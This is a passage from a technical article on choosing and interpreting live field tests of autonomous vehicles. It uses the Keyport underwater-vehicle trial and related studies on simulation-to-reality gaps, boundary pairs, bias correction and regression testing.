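| 4 | Whether the vehicle returns to a remaining mission area after transmitting or heads for the recovery point | It tests a decision about fuel and time, with no-go area 3 in a particularly difficult position |
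| 5 | Whether the vehicle transmits before it visits any mission area | Transmitting first can shorten the route enough to turn mission failure into success |

In pair 2, the scenario that looks easier has the worse safety result. When the no-go area is very close to the waypoint, the vehicle abandons the waypoint and stays out of the area. When the area is slightly farther away, the vehicle tries to reach the waypoint and enters the area, a failure that testing only the tightest arrangement would have missed.

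Mullins says the team considered these five types the most relevant to the vehicle's performance and the easiest to reproduce in the field. The team left out near-duplicates of these types, as well as software faults that appeared in only some runs of a scenario. Mullins considers the intermittent faults important but says that testing them would have taken more time on the water than the team had. If a fault appears in one run out of ten, two live runs of that scenario will miss it 81 per cent of the time.

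This was a sensible way to use 24 runs, but the team preferred scenarios in which they expected the vehicle to behave as it had in simulation. Good agreement on these ten would therefore not show how well the simulator predicts typical scenarios, let alone unreliable ones.

The plan was to run each scenario twice, which would take 20 runs and leave four for surprises. Repeating the runs makes it less likely that the results match the prediction by luck. Suppose the two scenarios in a pair don't really differ, and each succeeds half the time. One run of each would match the prediction by chance one time in four, and two runs of each would match it one time in 16.

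### Two thousand copies of each test

The search had used only overall mission and safety success to choose runs, so few runs were near the sub-boundaries the team now wanted to test. Even on a regular grid, 123,000 runs across thirteen parameters would be about 0.41 of each parameter's range apart. The team could not be sure how close each chosen scenario was to its boundary, or whether other boundaries lay nearby.

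To find out, they carried out a *dithering study*, in which they simulated slightly altered copies of each chosen test. They added random noise to the parameters of each scenario to make about 2,000 copies, or 20,000 for all ten. They then used sub-clustering to identify the behaviours that occurred among the copies. The distances below are in RAPT's rescaled units, so they don't convert directly into metres or minutes:

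| Pair | Distance to a boundary in the original data | Distance after dithering, for each scenario | What the team found nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.259 | 0.101 and 0.256 | The intended boundary |
| 2 | 0.340 | 0.050 and 0.042 | A different boundary, which depends on fuel |
| 3 | 0.247 | 0.050 and 0.042 | The intended boundary and a similar one beside it |
| 4 | 0.253 | 0.052 and 0.073 | The intended boundary and a similar one beside it |
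| 5 | 0.295 | 0.054 and 0.073 | The intended boundary |

Some of these figures may be wrong. The table in Mullins's dissertation gives pairs 3 and 4 the same scenario numbers, 21063 and 127386, but the text gives 61836 and 134243 for pair 4. Pairs 2 and 3 also have identical distances after dithering, which may be another copying error.

With extra runs, the listed distance to the nearest known boundary fell by more than half for nine of the ten scenarios. Some reduction was likely, because extra runs can only shorten this distance or leave it unchanged. But drops this large suggest that the original data gave a poor idea of how easily a small disturbance could change the result.

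The unexpected boundaries mattered more than the distances, and how much they mattered depended on their direction. Mullins calls two sub-boundaries *orthogonal* when a scenario can cross one without crossing the other. Pair 2 was near such a boundary, where the vehicle returns to its mission areas after transmitting if it has enough fuel and goes home if it has slightly less. That decision doesn't depend on whether the vehicle gave up waypoint 2 earlier, so the team kept the pair because it would still test the waypoint decision even if the rest of the route came out differently.

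*Parallel* sub-boundaries are harder to test because they lie side by side, with only a thin strip of one behaviour between them. In pair 3, a very small change in the length of the transmission window can make the vehicle complete one, two or three mission areas. Suppose that it completes one area if the window is shorter than 40 minutes, two if it is between 40 and 42, and three if it is longer. The tester picks windows of 39.5 and 41 minutes to test the change from one area to two:

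| How the real vehicle behaves | Areas completed with the 39.5-minute window | Areas completed with the 41-minute window |
|---|---|---|
| As in the simulation | 1 | 2 |
| As if the window were 2 minutes longer | 2 | 3 |
| As if the window were 4 minutes longer | 3 | 3 |

In the second row, the tester sees a change in behaviour but has tested the wrong boundary. In the third row, the behaviour does not change.

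The team prepared backup versions of pairs 3 and 4 with the two scenarios further apart. For pair 3, they lengthened the transmission window in scenario 21063 and shortened it in 127386. For pair 4, they raised the starting battery charge in 61836 and lowered it in 134243. They planned to run the original pairs first and switch to the backups only if the vehicle did not behave as predicted. They needed backups during the live tests because some original pairs fell entirely on one side of their boundary.

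A dithering study can also help a tester choose between candidate pairs. If the noise matches the errors the tester expects in the water, the share of copies that behave as intended is an estimate of the chance that the live test will work. A scenario in which 1,900 of 2,000 copies behave as intended is a much safer choice than one in which 1,100 do. But independent noise doesn't represent an *execution bias*, a difference between simulation and reality that shifts every live run in the same direction. To allow for one, the tester could also shift all the copies together, for example by making the simulated vehicle 10 per cent faster in every run.

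### How far apart should the two tests be?

If the two scenarios are very close together, a small simulator error can put both on the same side of the real boundary. If they are far apart, they will probably end differently, but the tester learns only that the boundary lies somewhere between them.

Suppose the simulator puts a boundary at a certain obstacle position, and the real boundary differs from it by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 metres. The tester places one scenario on each side, at equal distances from the simulated boundary:

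| Distance of each test from the simulated boundary | Chance that the real boundary lies between them | Width of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 38% | 10 m |
| 10 m | 68% | 20 m |
| 20 m | 95% | 40 m |
| 30 m | 99.7% | 60 m |

With four runs, it is better to start with two scenarios 20 metres from the simulated boundary, one on each side. If they end differently, a third run halfway between them narrows the gap to 20 metres, and a fourth narrows it to 10. This approach has a 95 per cent chance of bracketing the real boundary. Running a pair 5 metres from the simulated boundary twice also leaves a 10-metre gap, but has only a 38 per cent chance of bracketing the real one.

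This method assumes that each scenario gives the same result every time. If results vary, one unlucky run can send the tester to the wrong half of the gap, so it may be worth repeating runs, as the Keyport team planned. The method also assumes that only one boundary lies between the tests. If there are parallel boundaries, a vehicle might complete one mission area in one test of a wide pair and three in the other. The tester would know that performance changes, but not whether the middle behaviour occurs in the water. The Keyport plan was to start with close pairs and widen them when necessary, which makes sense if each pair is meant to test one boundary and the simulator is fairly accurate.

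### Different purposes need different tests

Mullins and colleagues would not run field tests where the vehicle's performance is already certain, but that certainty comes from the simulator. If the simulator wrongly predicts success across a whole region, tests near the known boundaries will not reveal the error.

*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of automated-driving tests at several companies, recommends assigning scenarios to simulation, a proving ground or public roads according to the evidence the tester needs, and weighing realism against cost and safety. For an underwater vehicle, four common purposes lead to quite different live tests:

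| Purpose | Suitable scenarios |
|---|---|
| Confirm a boundary | Pairs on opposite sides, far enough apart to allow for simulator error |
| Check the simulator | Scenarios spread over the whole testing space, including places where every simulated run succeeds |
| Estimate the success rate in use | Missions drawn at random in proportion to how often operators will carry them out |
| Avoid losing the vehicle | Scenarios whose altered copies all end safely |

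*Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), a US Department of Defense manual, favours spreading out the live tests used to check a simulator. The manual is for programmes that use simulation results in place of live data. It calls for live tests that match the simulated conditions and cover as much of the operational space as possible, so that evaluators extrapolate as little as they can. It suggests using space-filling designs to choose the tests and statistical methods to calculate how many are enough. Five boundary pairs would be a weak set of tests by this standard, although the manual came out seven years after Keyport and covers a more formal kind of evaluation.

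Boundary tests can be useful for checking a simulator because they are sensitive to small errors in it. If the real vehicle is 5 per cent faster than the simulated one, both may succeed in an easy scenario, so a yes-or-no score won't reveal the error. Near a boundary, the same error could reverse the result. Testers can also detect the error in an easy scenario if they compare continuous measurements, such as when the vehicle reached each waypoint. This is a good reason to record the full route in every live test.

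The manual also forbids validating a simulator with the data used to build or adjust it. If a tester uses the first eight of 24 runs to correct the simulated speed, the tester can check that correction only against the other 16. The manual distinguishes statistical uncertainty from systematic uncertainty, and only the first shrinks with more runs. Running a pair ten times instead of twice would measure random variation more precisely but would not remove an execution bias.

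Guidance on choosing where to test is closer to RAPT's approach. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) recommends automated boundary searches for finding "focus areas for real-world testing" and lists RAPT as one of three tools, citing only the 2017 article about it. The guidebook warns that the method needs sufficiently representative simulations, but it doesn't specify how far from a boundary to test or how to divide live runs between purposes.

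Testers must also check that a live test can produce the evidence they want. *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD* (2025) automates this step by comparing what a test requires with what each test environment can provide. (An ODD, or operational design domain, is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work.) At Keyport, this check would have flagged the vehicle's lack of a real sonar.

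A tester can protect the vehicle by starting well away from a dangerous boundary and moving closer only if the runs go as predicted. If none of 2,000 dithered copies ends in the loss of the vehicle, the 3/n bound puts the chance of a loss below about 0.15 per cent, provided the simulator is accurate and the noise is realistic. At Keyport, the no-go areas were only lines on a chart, so the vehicle could commit the violation predicted in each of pairs 1 and 2 without hitting anything.

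The 2025 guidebook also recommends *runtime assurance*, a separate monitor that can take control and put the vehicle into a safe state, so testers can try more aggressive scenarios. But if the monitor takes control before a predicted collision, the tester can't be certain that the vehicle would have collided. The tester should therefore record interventions as a separate outcome and set the monitor's limits so that it doesn't routinely act before the vehicle reaches the boundary. The guidebook describes defining a safety limit that depends on many variables, and checking it in real time, as a significant challenge.

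### Why boundary tests don't give a success rate

Boundary tests deliberately include many difficult scenarios, so their success rate can be very different from the rate in ordinary use. Suppose a vehicle succeeds on 99 per cent of missions far from a boundary and 50 per cent of those near one. One operator works mostly in open water and another in a crowded harbour:

| | Open water | Crowded harbour |
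|---|---|---|
| Share of missions near a boundary | 5% | 60% |
| Success rate over all missions | 97% | 70% |
| Expected successes in 24 boundary tests | 12 | 12 |

Twelve successes in 24 boundary tests would be typical for both operators, although one can expect far more failures than the other. Reweighting can correct for this only if the tester has live results from both kinds of mission. Suppose the open-water operator makes 12 runs near boundaries, of which six succeed, and 12 runs far from them, all successful. The weighted estimate is

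0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 100% = 97.5%.

If all 24 runs were near boundaries, the tester would have no live evidence about the other 95 per cent of missions, and weighting the results differently could not make up for that.

Even the weighted estimate is uncertain. Twelve successes out of 12 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22 per cent, so the overall success rate could be as low as about 77 per cent. Using all 24 runs on randomly chosen missions would help only a little. If they all succeeded, the tester could be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below about 12 per cent.

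### Adding simulated runs to the estimate

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, combine a few live runs with many simulated ones to get a more precise estimate. The tester simulates each live scenario as well, which gives n pairs of results, and then simulates k further scenarios. The estimate of average live performance is

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) Σ βG′ⱼ.

Here Fᵢ is the live result in scenario i, Gᵢ is the simulated result in the same scenario, and G′ⱼ is the result of an extra simulation. The number β sets how strongly the simulations affect the estimate.

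The formula corrects for live tests that happened to be unusually hard or easy. Suppose a vehicle's average clearance is 60 metres in 20 live runs and 70 metres in simulations of the same 20 scenarios. The average over thousands of other simulations is 80 metres. According to the simulator, then, the live scenarios were about 10 metres harder than usual. With β = 1, the estimate becomes 60 + (80 − 70) = 70 metres. With β = 0.5, it is 65 metres. The simulator's results have to rise and fall with the live ones, but the clearances it gives don't have to be right.

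The benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between live and simulated results. With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × [1 − ρ²k/(k + n)] × Var(F).

If simulations are so cheap that k is far larger than n, then n live runs are worth about n/(1 − ρ²) live runs without simulation. For 24 live runs, this gives:

| Correlation between live and simulated results | Equivalent number of live runs |
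|---|---|
| 0.07 | 24 |
| 0.59 | 37 |
| 0.90 | 126 |

Luo and colleagues found examples at both ends of this range. For self-driving cars at intersections, they measured the closest distance to another vehicle in 138 paired runs and 781 extra simulations. The combined estimate was as precise as one from 807 live runs alone. However, their simulator reconstructed scenes from recordings of real drives, so it already had the correct roads and traffic. Before an underwater trial, a simulator has to rely on a forecast of the currents. The tester could probably improve the correlation by rerunning the simulations afterwards with the currents measured that day.

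In a test of how accurately a four-legged robot followed speed commands, the correlation between simulated and live results was only 0.07, and 400 extra simulations reduced the variance of the estimate by 0.3 per cent. Luo and colleagues then used some of the 200 paired runs to train a model that predicts live results from simulated ones. This raised the correlation to about 0.6, but the runs used for training could not also contribute to the estimate. They report that matching the improvement without simulation would have taken 38 per cent more live tests. But the published variances imply a gain of only about 6 per cent over using all 200 live runs directly.

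A moderate correlation between simulated and live results also reduces the number of live trials only modestly. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combined 60 paired trials of a robot with hundreds of extra simulations. The average correlation was 0.59, and the method needed a little over 20 per cent fewer live trials. With only 24 pairs, a tester could not measure the correlation well, because an observed value of 0.59 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.25 to 0.80.

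Boundary pairs don't fit this method, because Luo and colleagues assume that the tester draws all scenarios at random from expected use. Suppose the open-water operator's 24 boundary tests succeed half the time, both live and in simulation, and the simulator predicts 97 per cent success over all missions. With β = 1, the estimate is 50 + (97 − 50) = 97 per cent. The live tests have confirmed the simulator's success rate only near boundaries, so relying on this estimate means assuming that the simulator is just as accurate everywhere else.

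The extra simulations must also represent expected use, so RAPT's 120,000 adaptively chosen runs would not qualify. The 30,000 global runs would qualify only if operators used every part of the testing space equally often. Luo and colleagues suggest later work could correct for targeted sampling by reweighting. They also point out that an average can hide poor performance in rare but dangerous conditions, where boundary tests are more informative.

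### Choosing each live test from the last result

Testers can also apply adaptive sampling to the live runs. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, tested a robot arm while varying the position of an object, the height of the table and the camera's viewpoint. After a few random trials, their program fits a surrogate model to the live scores and uses it to choose the next trial. Some versions choose the setting where the model is least certain, and others choose the one that is expected to most reduce uncertainty across all the settings.

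Liao and colleagues collected 2,331 live results across three tasks to measure how many trials adaptive selection saves. With a budget of 100 trials per task, it typically saved 20 to 40 trials compared with random selection. They aimed to predict the robot's score everywhere, so their method doesn't necessarily place trials on both sides of a boundary.

At Keyport, 24 runs would have been too few to build a useful model of 13 parameters from live data alone. It would be more practical to keep the simulated map and use the live runs to learn how it differs from reality. For example, if the first runs suggest that the vehicle uses less battery than predicted, the tester can lower the starting charge in later scenarios to avoid using up runs on the wrong side of a boundary.

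The most informative run may not be the best one to do next if it takes too long to set up. *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (2025) therefore considers the time each trial takes when choosing the next one. At sea, a tester might run several scenarios that need the same tide before moving on, even if another scenario ranks slightly higher. Bad weather can end a trial early, as it did at Keyport, so it makes sense to run at least one complete pair of each important type before repeating any of them.

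## Do simulated boundaries hold in live tests and after software changes?

At Keyport, the vehicle made the predicted decisions for three of the five boundary pairs that the team had chosen from the simulated map. For the other two, the team had to change the scenarios during the trial before the boundary appeared. The vehicle was an Iver2, an underwater robot about 1.5 metres long, running APL's own decision-making software as a stand-in test subject. Mullins describes the results of 14 to 17 November 2017 pair by pair:

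| Pair | Decision tested | What happened in the water |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enter no-go area 1 on the way to a waypoint, or stay clear | Both scenarios matched the simulation |
| 2 | Give up waypoint 2, or try to reach it | The decision matched, but the rest of the route differed |
| 3 | Complete the mission areas, or leave early to transmit | Both original scenarios fell on the same side of the boundary, which appeared after the team changed them |
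| 4 | Return to a mission area after transmitting, or go home | As for pair 3, but one changed scenario still ended earlier than predicted |
| 5 | Transmit before visiting any mission area | Both scenarios matched, with one run of each before bad weather stopped the trial |

Pairs 1 and 2 depend mainly on how close a no-go area is to a waypoint, so errors in timing or battery use had little effect on the decisions they tested. In pair 2, the vehicle progressed through the mission faster than predicted and had more energy left, so it took a different route after transmitting. The team had expected this from its dithering study.

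Pairs 3 and 4 depend on time and energy. The two scenarios in pair 4 differed mainly by a small amount of starting charge, so a small error was enough to put both on the same side of the boundary. The team lowered the charge in one, which moved it across the boundary, but the vehicle then headed home sooner than the simulation had predicted. Mullins says the team had underestimated how sensitive the decision to head home was to the charge and the transmission time.

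Pair 5 also depends on time and energy, yet it matched. Its scenarios may have had more room for error in the direction that mattered, or the currents may have been closer to the forecast that day. With only one run of each scenario, we can't tell why it matched.

### Execution bias

The team soon found that the tidal data they had received bore almost no relation to the real currents. The vehicle also travelled at a different speed from the simulated one. Together, these errors made it behave as if the transmission windows were later and the battery fuller than they were. Mullins treats this execution bias as a shift of every boundary in the testing space:

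live result at x ≈ simulated result at x + b,

where x is a scenario and b is the same for all scenarios.

Suppose the simulated vehicle completes its mission only if it starts with more than 16 per cent charge, and the real one behaves as if it had 3 points more than it does, so its boundary is at 13 per cent. A tester who runs live scenarios at 15 and 17 per cent sees both succeed and doesn't find the boundary. Lowering both by 3 points, to 12 and 14 per cent, puts them on opposite sides of the real boundary.

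A bias moves a boundary rather than just blurring it, as random variation does. Mullins and colleagues found that distance-based boundaries stay in place when the vehicle's navigation drifts, but an error in energy use makes the vehicle turn back earlier or later, which would move even these boundaries.

Mullins's account is inconsistent about the vehicle's speed. Mullins writes that the Iver2 was faster in the water than in the simulation, but attributes the result of pair 3 to a slower speed and later mentions "slower speeds" again. The decision to lower the starting charge is consistent with a faster vehicle, because it would finish with more energy than predicted.

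Both statements could be true if the simulator had the current wrong. Suppose it assumes a speed of 1.5 metres per second in still water, while the real vehicle moves through the water at 1.6 with a current of 0.3. The vehicle then travels at 1.9 metres per second with the current, 27 per cent faster than simulated, and at 1.3 against it, 13 per cent slower. Mullins doesn't offer this explanation, and the published account lacks the measurements needed to check it.

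The example also shows why a single shift is only an approximation. A speed error builds up over a long route, so it moves the boundaries of long missions further than those of short ones. The effect of a current depends on the direction of travel and the time of day.

### How strong is the Keyport evidence?

Mullins concludes that all the targeted behaviours appeared and that the trial validated the simulation. Mullins also reports that, in every scenario, either the original search or the dithering study had predicted what the vehicle did.

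That test is easy to pass, because the altered copies in the dithering study behaved in several ways. For pair 3, a live run that completed one, two or three mission areas would have matched one of the copies. The match shows that the simulation produced the right kinds of behaviour, but not that it put the boundary in the right place.

Changing the scenarios during the trial weakens the evidence in a similar way. If a tester keeps lowering the starting charge, any vehicle that monitors its battery will eventually turn back. How far the team had to move each scenario would be more informative, but Mullins doesn't give those amounts. Mullins is also inconsistent about what the team changed in pair 3, giving the length of the transmission window in one place and the starting charge in another.

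The trial was also limited to one vehicle and to software that APL had written itself, so it did not test an unfamiliar product. The obstacles were virtual, and a simulated sonar detected them. The team could repeat each scenario only once or twice, and Mullins shows the results as overlaid tracks on a chart instead of a table of scores for each run.

Mullins describes the trial as the first study to take tests from a search-based method into the field. The trial provides good evidence that decisions based on a mission's layout can carry over from simulation to the water. It also shows that close pairs based on time or energy may not straddle the real boundary if the simulated current is wrong.

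### Do simulated failures recur in other live tests?

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, repeated simulated tests of a self-driving car on a track at the GoMentum test site in California. Five of the eight track runs of scenarios that had been unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track. Of the runs that had been safe in simulation, 93.3 per cent were safe on the track, which would fit 14 out of 15. The samples are small, so five out of eight is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 24 to 91 per cent.

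*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) tested software for search-and-rescue drones. After 11,160 simulated tests, the researchers chose six faults they could safely try in real flight, and four recurred. In one, the drone switched rapidly between two modes and nearly crashed before the pilot took over. The other two faults both involved a geofence, a virtual limit on where the drone may fly. In simulation, the drone failed to respond promptly when a pilot tried to take control after it crossed the geofence, but the real drone responded correctly. Knowing a common cause like this lets a tester distrust every boundary that involves a geofence and keep relying on the others.

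*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) altered the camera images of a small rover to make it leave its track. The researchers ran 60 alterations twice each in simulation and compared both results with a physical run. The three studies found:

| System | Simulated failures that also failed live | Simulated successes that also succeeded live |
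|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | 5 of 8 runs (62.5%) | 93.3% of runs |
| Drone | 4 of 6 faults (67%) | Not tested |
| Rover | 58 of 61 comparisons (95%) | 31 of 59 comparisons (53%) |

For the rover, failure in simulation was a strong sign that it would fail in the live test, but success in simulation was weak evidence that it would succeed. Some of the 28 missed failures could be due to the difference in tracks rather than to the simulator. The simulated track was a large oval with long straights, while the physical one was U-shaped with tighter turns, which left the rover less room to recover.

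The rates also depend on which tests the researchers chose. They searched for harmful alterations, and about 43 of the 60 made the physical rover fail. With so many real failures, a prediction of success was more likely to be wrong than it would be on ordinary drives. Averaging the three studies into one figure for how well simulation works would therefore be a mistake.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, describe two ways a simulator can mislead: *false alarms*, where a simulated failure doesn't occur in reality, and *false confidence*, where the simulator misses a real failure. Of the 235 studies they reviewed on differences between simulated and real driving, only 61 reported more than one type of measure, such as sensor accuracy together with driving behaviour. Even a study with several measures may not show which difference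 changed a test's result.

One simulator can produce both kinds of error. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) ran a small vehicle with two driving programs. One was a neural network that steers directly from camera images. The other was a modular program that first locates obstacles with a laser scanner and then plans a path. The numbers of failed runs were:

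| Program and course | Real world | Full simulation | Real vehicle, simulated sensors | Real vehicle and sensors, virtual objects added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, difficult course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular program, difficult course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Neural network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

On the same difficult course, full simulation made the neural network look much worse than it was and the modular program much better. When the researchers gave the modular program the exact positions of the obstacles, it succeeded in every real and simulated run, so its failures in real runs came from how it detected obstacles. Using a real vehicle with simulated sensors helped only a little.

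The simulated sonar at Keyport leaves a similar doubt, because a real one might have missed obstacles and so moved some of the boundaries.

None of these studies measured how far a boundary had moved. A simulator can match reality almost everywhere and still be useless for choosing close pairs of scenarios on either side of a boundary. Suppose starting charge alone decides the outcome and can take any value from 0 to 100 per cent. If the simulator puts the boundary at 16 per cent when it is really at 13, it gives the wrong result in only 3 per cent of scenarios. But a pair chosen at 15.5 and 16.5 per cent would both be on the same side of the real boundary.

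### Correcting a map with live results

The Keyport team adjusted its scenarios by hand. Mullins later wrote that it would be useful to estimate the bias automatically and apply it to the remaining predictions.

A tester could begin with yes-or-no results. Suppose the simulated boundary is at 16 per cent charge. If the real vehicle completes the mission at 15 per cent, the real boundary is below 15 per cent, so it has shifted by more than 1 point. If the vehicle turns back at 12 per cent, the shift is less than 4 points. Each run narrows the range only in the direction the tester varied the scenario, so these two runs give no information about a shift in the transmission window.

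Continuous measurements are much more informative. In the example with a current, one leg in each direction is enough to separate the two errors. The average of 1.9 and 1.3 gives the vehicle's speed through the water, 1.6 metres per second, and half the difference gives the current, 0.3 metres per second. The tester can enter both values in the simulator and rerun the scenarios. This is better than moving every boundary by the same amount, because the simulator calculates how the errors affect each mission.

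Rerunning the whole search between two trials may take too long, but repeating the much smaller dithering study with the corrected speed and current would show whether each planned pair still straddles its boundary. Later live runs can test the correction.

In a related check, Fremont and colleagues measured what happened on the track and simulated the scenarios again with those values. If the new simulation matches the live result, the original mismatch probably arose because the track run differed from the plan. If it doesn't match, the simulator may misrepresent the vehicle, its sensors or its surroundings.

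Comparing several simulators can't replace this check. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* treats a failure as valid only if it occurs in all three simulators it uses. This is an easy way to discard failures caused by a fault in one simulator, but three simulators with the same wrong tidal data could agree and still be wrong.

When the cause of a mismatch is unknown, a *multi-fidelity model* can learn a correction from the results. It combines many cheap runs with a few costly ones. A common form is

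f_live(x) = ρ × f_sim(x) + δ(x).

Here f_sim is the simulated score, ρ is a scaling factor, and δ is a correction that may vary between scenarios. The tester runs some scenarios both live and in simulation, then fits a Gaussian process to the differences. Near those scenarios, the prediction depends mostly on the live results, and elsewhere it depends mostly on the simulation.

*Multi-fidelity hydrodynamic analysis of an autonomous surface vehicle at surveying speed* (2022) combined two calculations of water flow, one requiring less computation than the other, to predict how a catamaran-shaped survey vehicle would perform with different loads and centres of mass. This limited the total computation needed. Both calculations were simulations, so the study doesn't show how well a few trials at sea would correct a simulated map.

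The formula also suits smooth differences better than shifted boundaries. Suppose the simulated vehicle turns back 400 metres from its target below 16 per cent charge and otherwise comes within 20 metres. The real vehicle does the same, but its boundary is at 13 per cent:

| Starting charge | Simulated closest distance | Live closest distance | Correction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 400 m | 400 m | 0 m |
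| 14% | 400 m | 20 m | −380 m |
| 18% | 20 m | 20 m | 0 m |

The correction is zero except in a narrow strip. A smooth model fitted to a few live runs could easily miss the strip or spread the correction too widely. A model that shifts the scenario, f_sim(x + b), needs only one number here. In a trial as small as Keyport, estimating a few physical errors, such as those in speed, current and battery use, is much more realistic than learning a separate correction for every part of the testing space.

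### What survives a software update?

A software update can move boundaries even if the vehicle and the sea stay the same. To guard against unwanted changes, software teams usually rerun *regression tests* after an update to check that everything still works. They may save time by rerunning only the tests that involve the changed code. *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that this approach assumes changes have only local effects, which isn't true of autonomous systems. For example, if a developer makes an underwater vehicle keep 10 metres farther from obstacles, its routes get longer and it uses more energy. The boundary at which it gives up its mission may then move, although nobody changed the code for that decision.

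An engineer interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* said that a neural network may also behave differently after developers convert and optimise it for the vehicle's smaller computer. A map of the original network's performance boundaries might not apply to the converted one.

Biagiola and Tonella provide some of the most direct measurements of how boundary pairs carry over between versions. They saved four versions of a lane-keeping network at successive stages of its training. They found boundary pairs for each version and then ran the other versions from the same starting states. Comparing each version with the next gives:

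| Versions compared | New version succeeds where the old one succeeded | New version succeeds where the old one failed | Pairs that are still boundary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 99% | 96% | 3–4% |
| 2 and 3 | 98% | 84% | 14–16% |
| 3 and 4 | 97% | 62% | 35–38% |

The last column follows from the other two, because a pair still marks the old boundary only if the new version succeeds in one state and fails in the other. Almost none of the first version's pairs still marked a boundary after the next stage of training. More pairs remained valid between the last two versions, which performed about equally well overall, but most did not.

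Part of this loss may be due to chance, because many of these pairs may not recur reliably even for the network that produced them. The comparison doesn't include how often each version succeeds when rerun on its own pairs, so it can't separate the effect of training from random variation. The study was also done entirely in simulation.

Retraining can change where a system fails with little effect on its average success rate. Biagiola and Tonella retrained the fourth version on boundary pairs from a simpler search they used for comparison. Average success on eight unfamiliar tracks went from 18.8 to 19.5 per cent, but on one track it fell from 56 per cent to almost zero, and on another it rose from zero to 41 per cent. The retrained networks still succeeded every time on the original training track, so a test on that track alone would have shown no change.

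Old faults can also remain for a long time. The drone researchers tested a copy of the software frozen in January 2024. By July 2025, developers had made 889 more changes to the main version but had found only one of the eight genuine faults that the search revealed. This suggests the other seven may have survived, but the researchers didn't rerun their tests on the newer version, and some changes could have removed or moved a fault without anyone noticing.

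### Boundary pairs as regression tests

A boundary pair is a sensitive regression test because a small change in the software can reverse one of its results. Suppose a tester has ten pairs at different places along a boundary, and the two runs in each pair differ by 1 percentage point of starting charge. If an update moves the boundary by half a point, each pair has about an even chance of including a changed result, so the tester can expect about five changes from 20 runs. If starting charge alone decides the outcome, the tester would need about 1,000 runs spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent to expect as many.

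The pair also shows whether the failure region has grown or shrunk at that point. It has grown if the scenario that used to succeed now fails, and shrunk if the one that used to fail now succeeds.

All four versions of Biagiola and Tonella's network could drive two laps of the training track without leaving the lane. But when the first version started from states in which the fourth had succeeded, it succeeded only 17 per cent of the time. If an update had accidentally reduced the fourth version to the standard of the first, the boundary pairs would have revealed a decline that the two-lap test missed.

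This sensitivity can also flag many harmless changes. A vehicle that turns back slightly earlier may be safer, yet it could reverse the results of dozens of pairs. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) looks for scenarios in which the original and updated versions behave differently. It names defining correct behaviour as one of the main challenges. Comparing versions finds changes without such a definition, but an engineer still has to decide which of them are improvements.

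Rerunning old pairs also can't reveal a new failure region far from the old boundaries, so a tester should rerun some randomly chosen scenarios as well. If the tester has stored the old results, only the new version needs to run. If 3,000 random scenarios all give the same results as before, then by the 3/n bound the two versions probably differ in less than 0.1 per cent of the testing space. This assumes that each version always gives the same result for the same scenario. Rerunning the 765 underwater pairs discussed earlier would add 1,530 runs. Together, these checks would take about 0.5 per cent as many simulations as the original search. The tester could then search again around any pair that had changed.

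Apparently no one has published a test of whether the five Keyport pairs still mark boundaries for later versions of APL's software, in simulation or in the water. Some of what the team learned about the vehicle could still be useful after an update. If the Iver2 really used less energy than the simulator predicted, a corrected energy model should also improve simulations of the new software. The tidal error would not carry over, because the currents change from day to day.

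When the software changes, testers should carry over the physical measurement but not the boundary shift, because the shift depends on the software. In the small-vehicle experiment, the same simulator underestimated one driving program's performance and overestimated the other's. An update that changes how the software uses its battery estimate could also make the same energy error move a boundary by a different amount or in the opposite direction.
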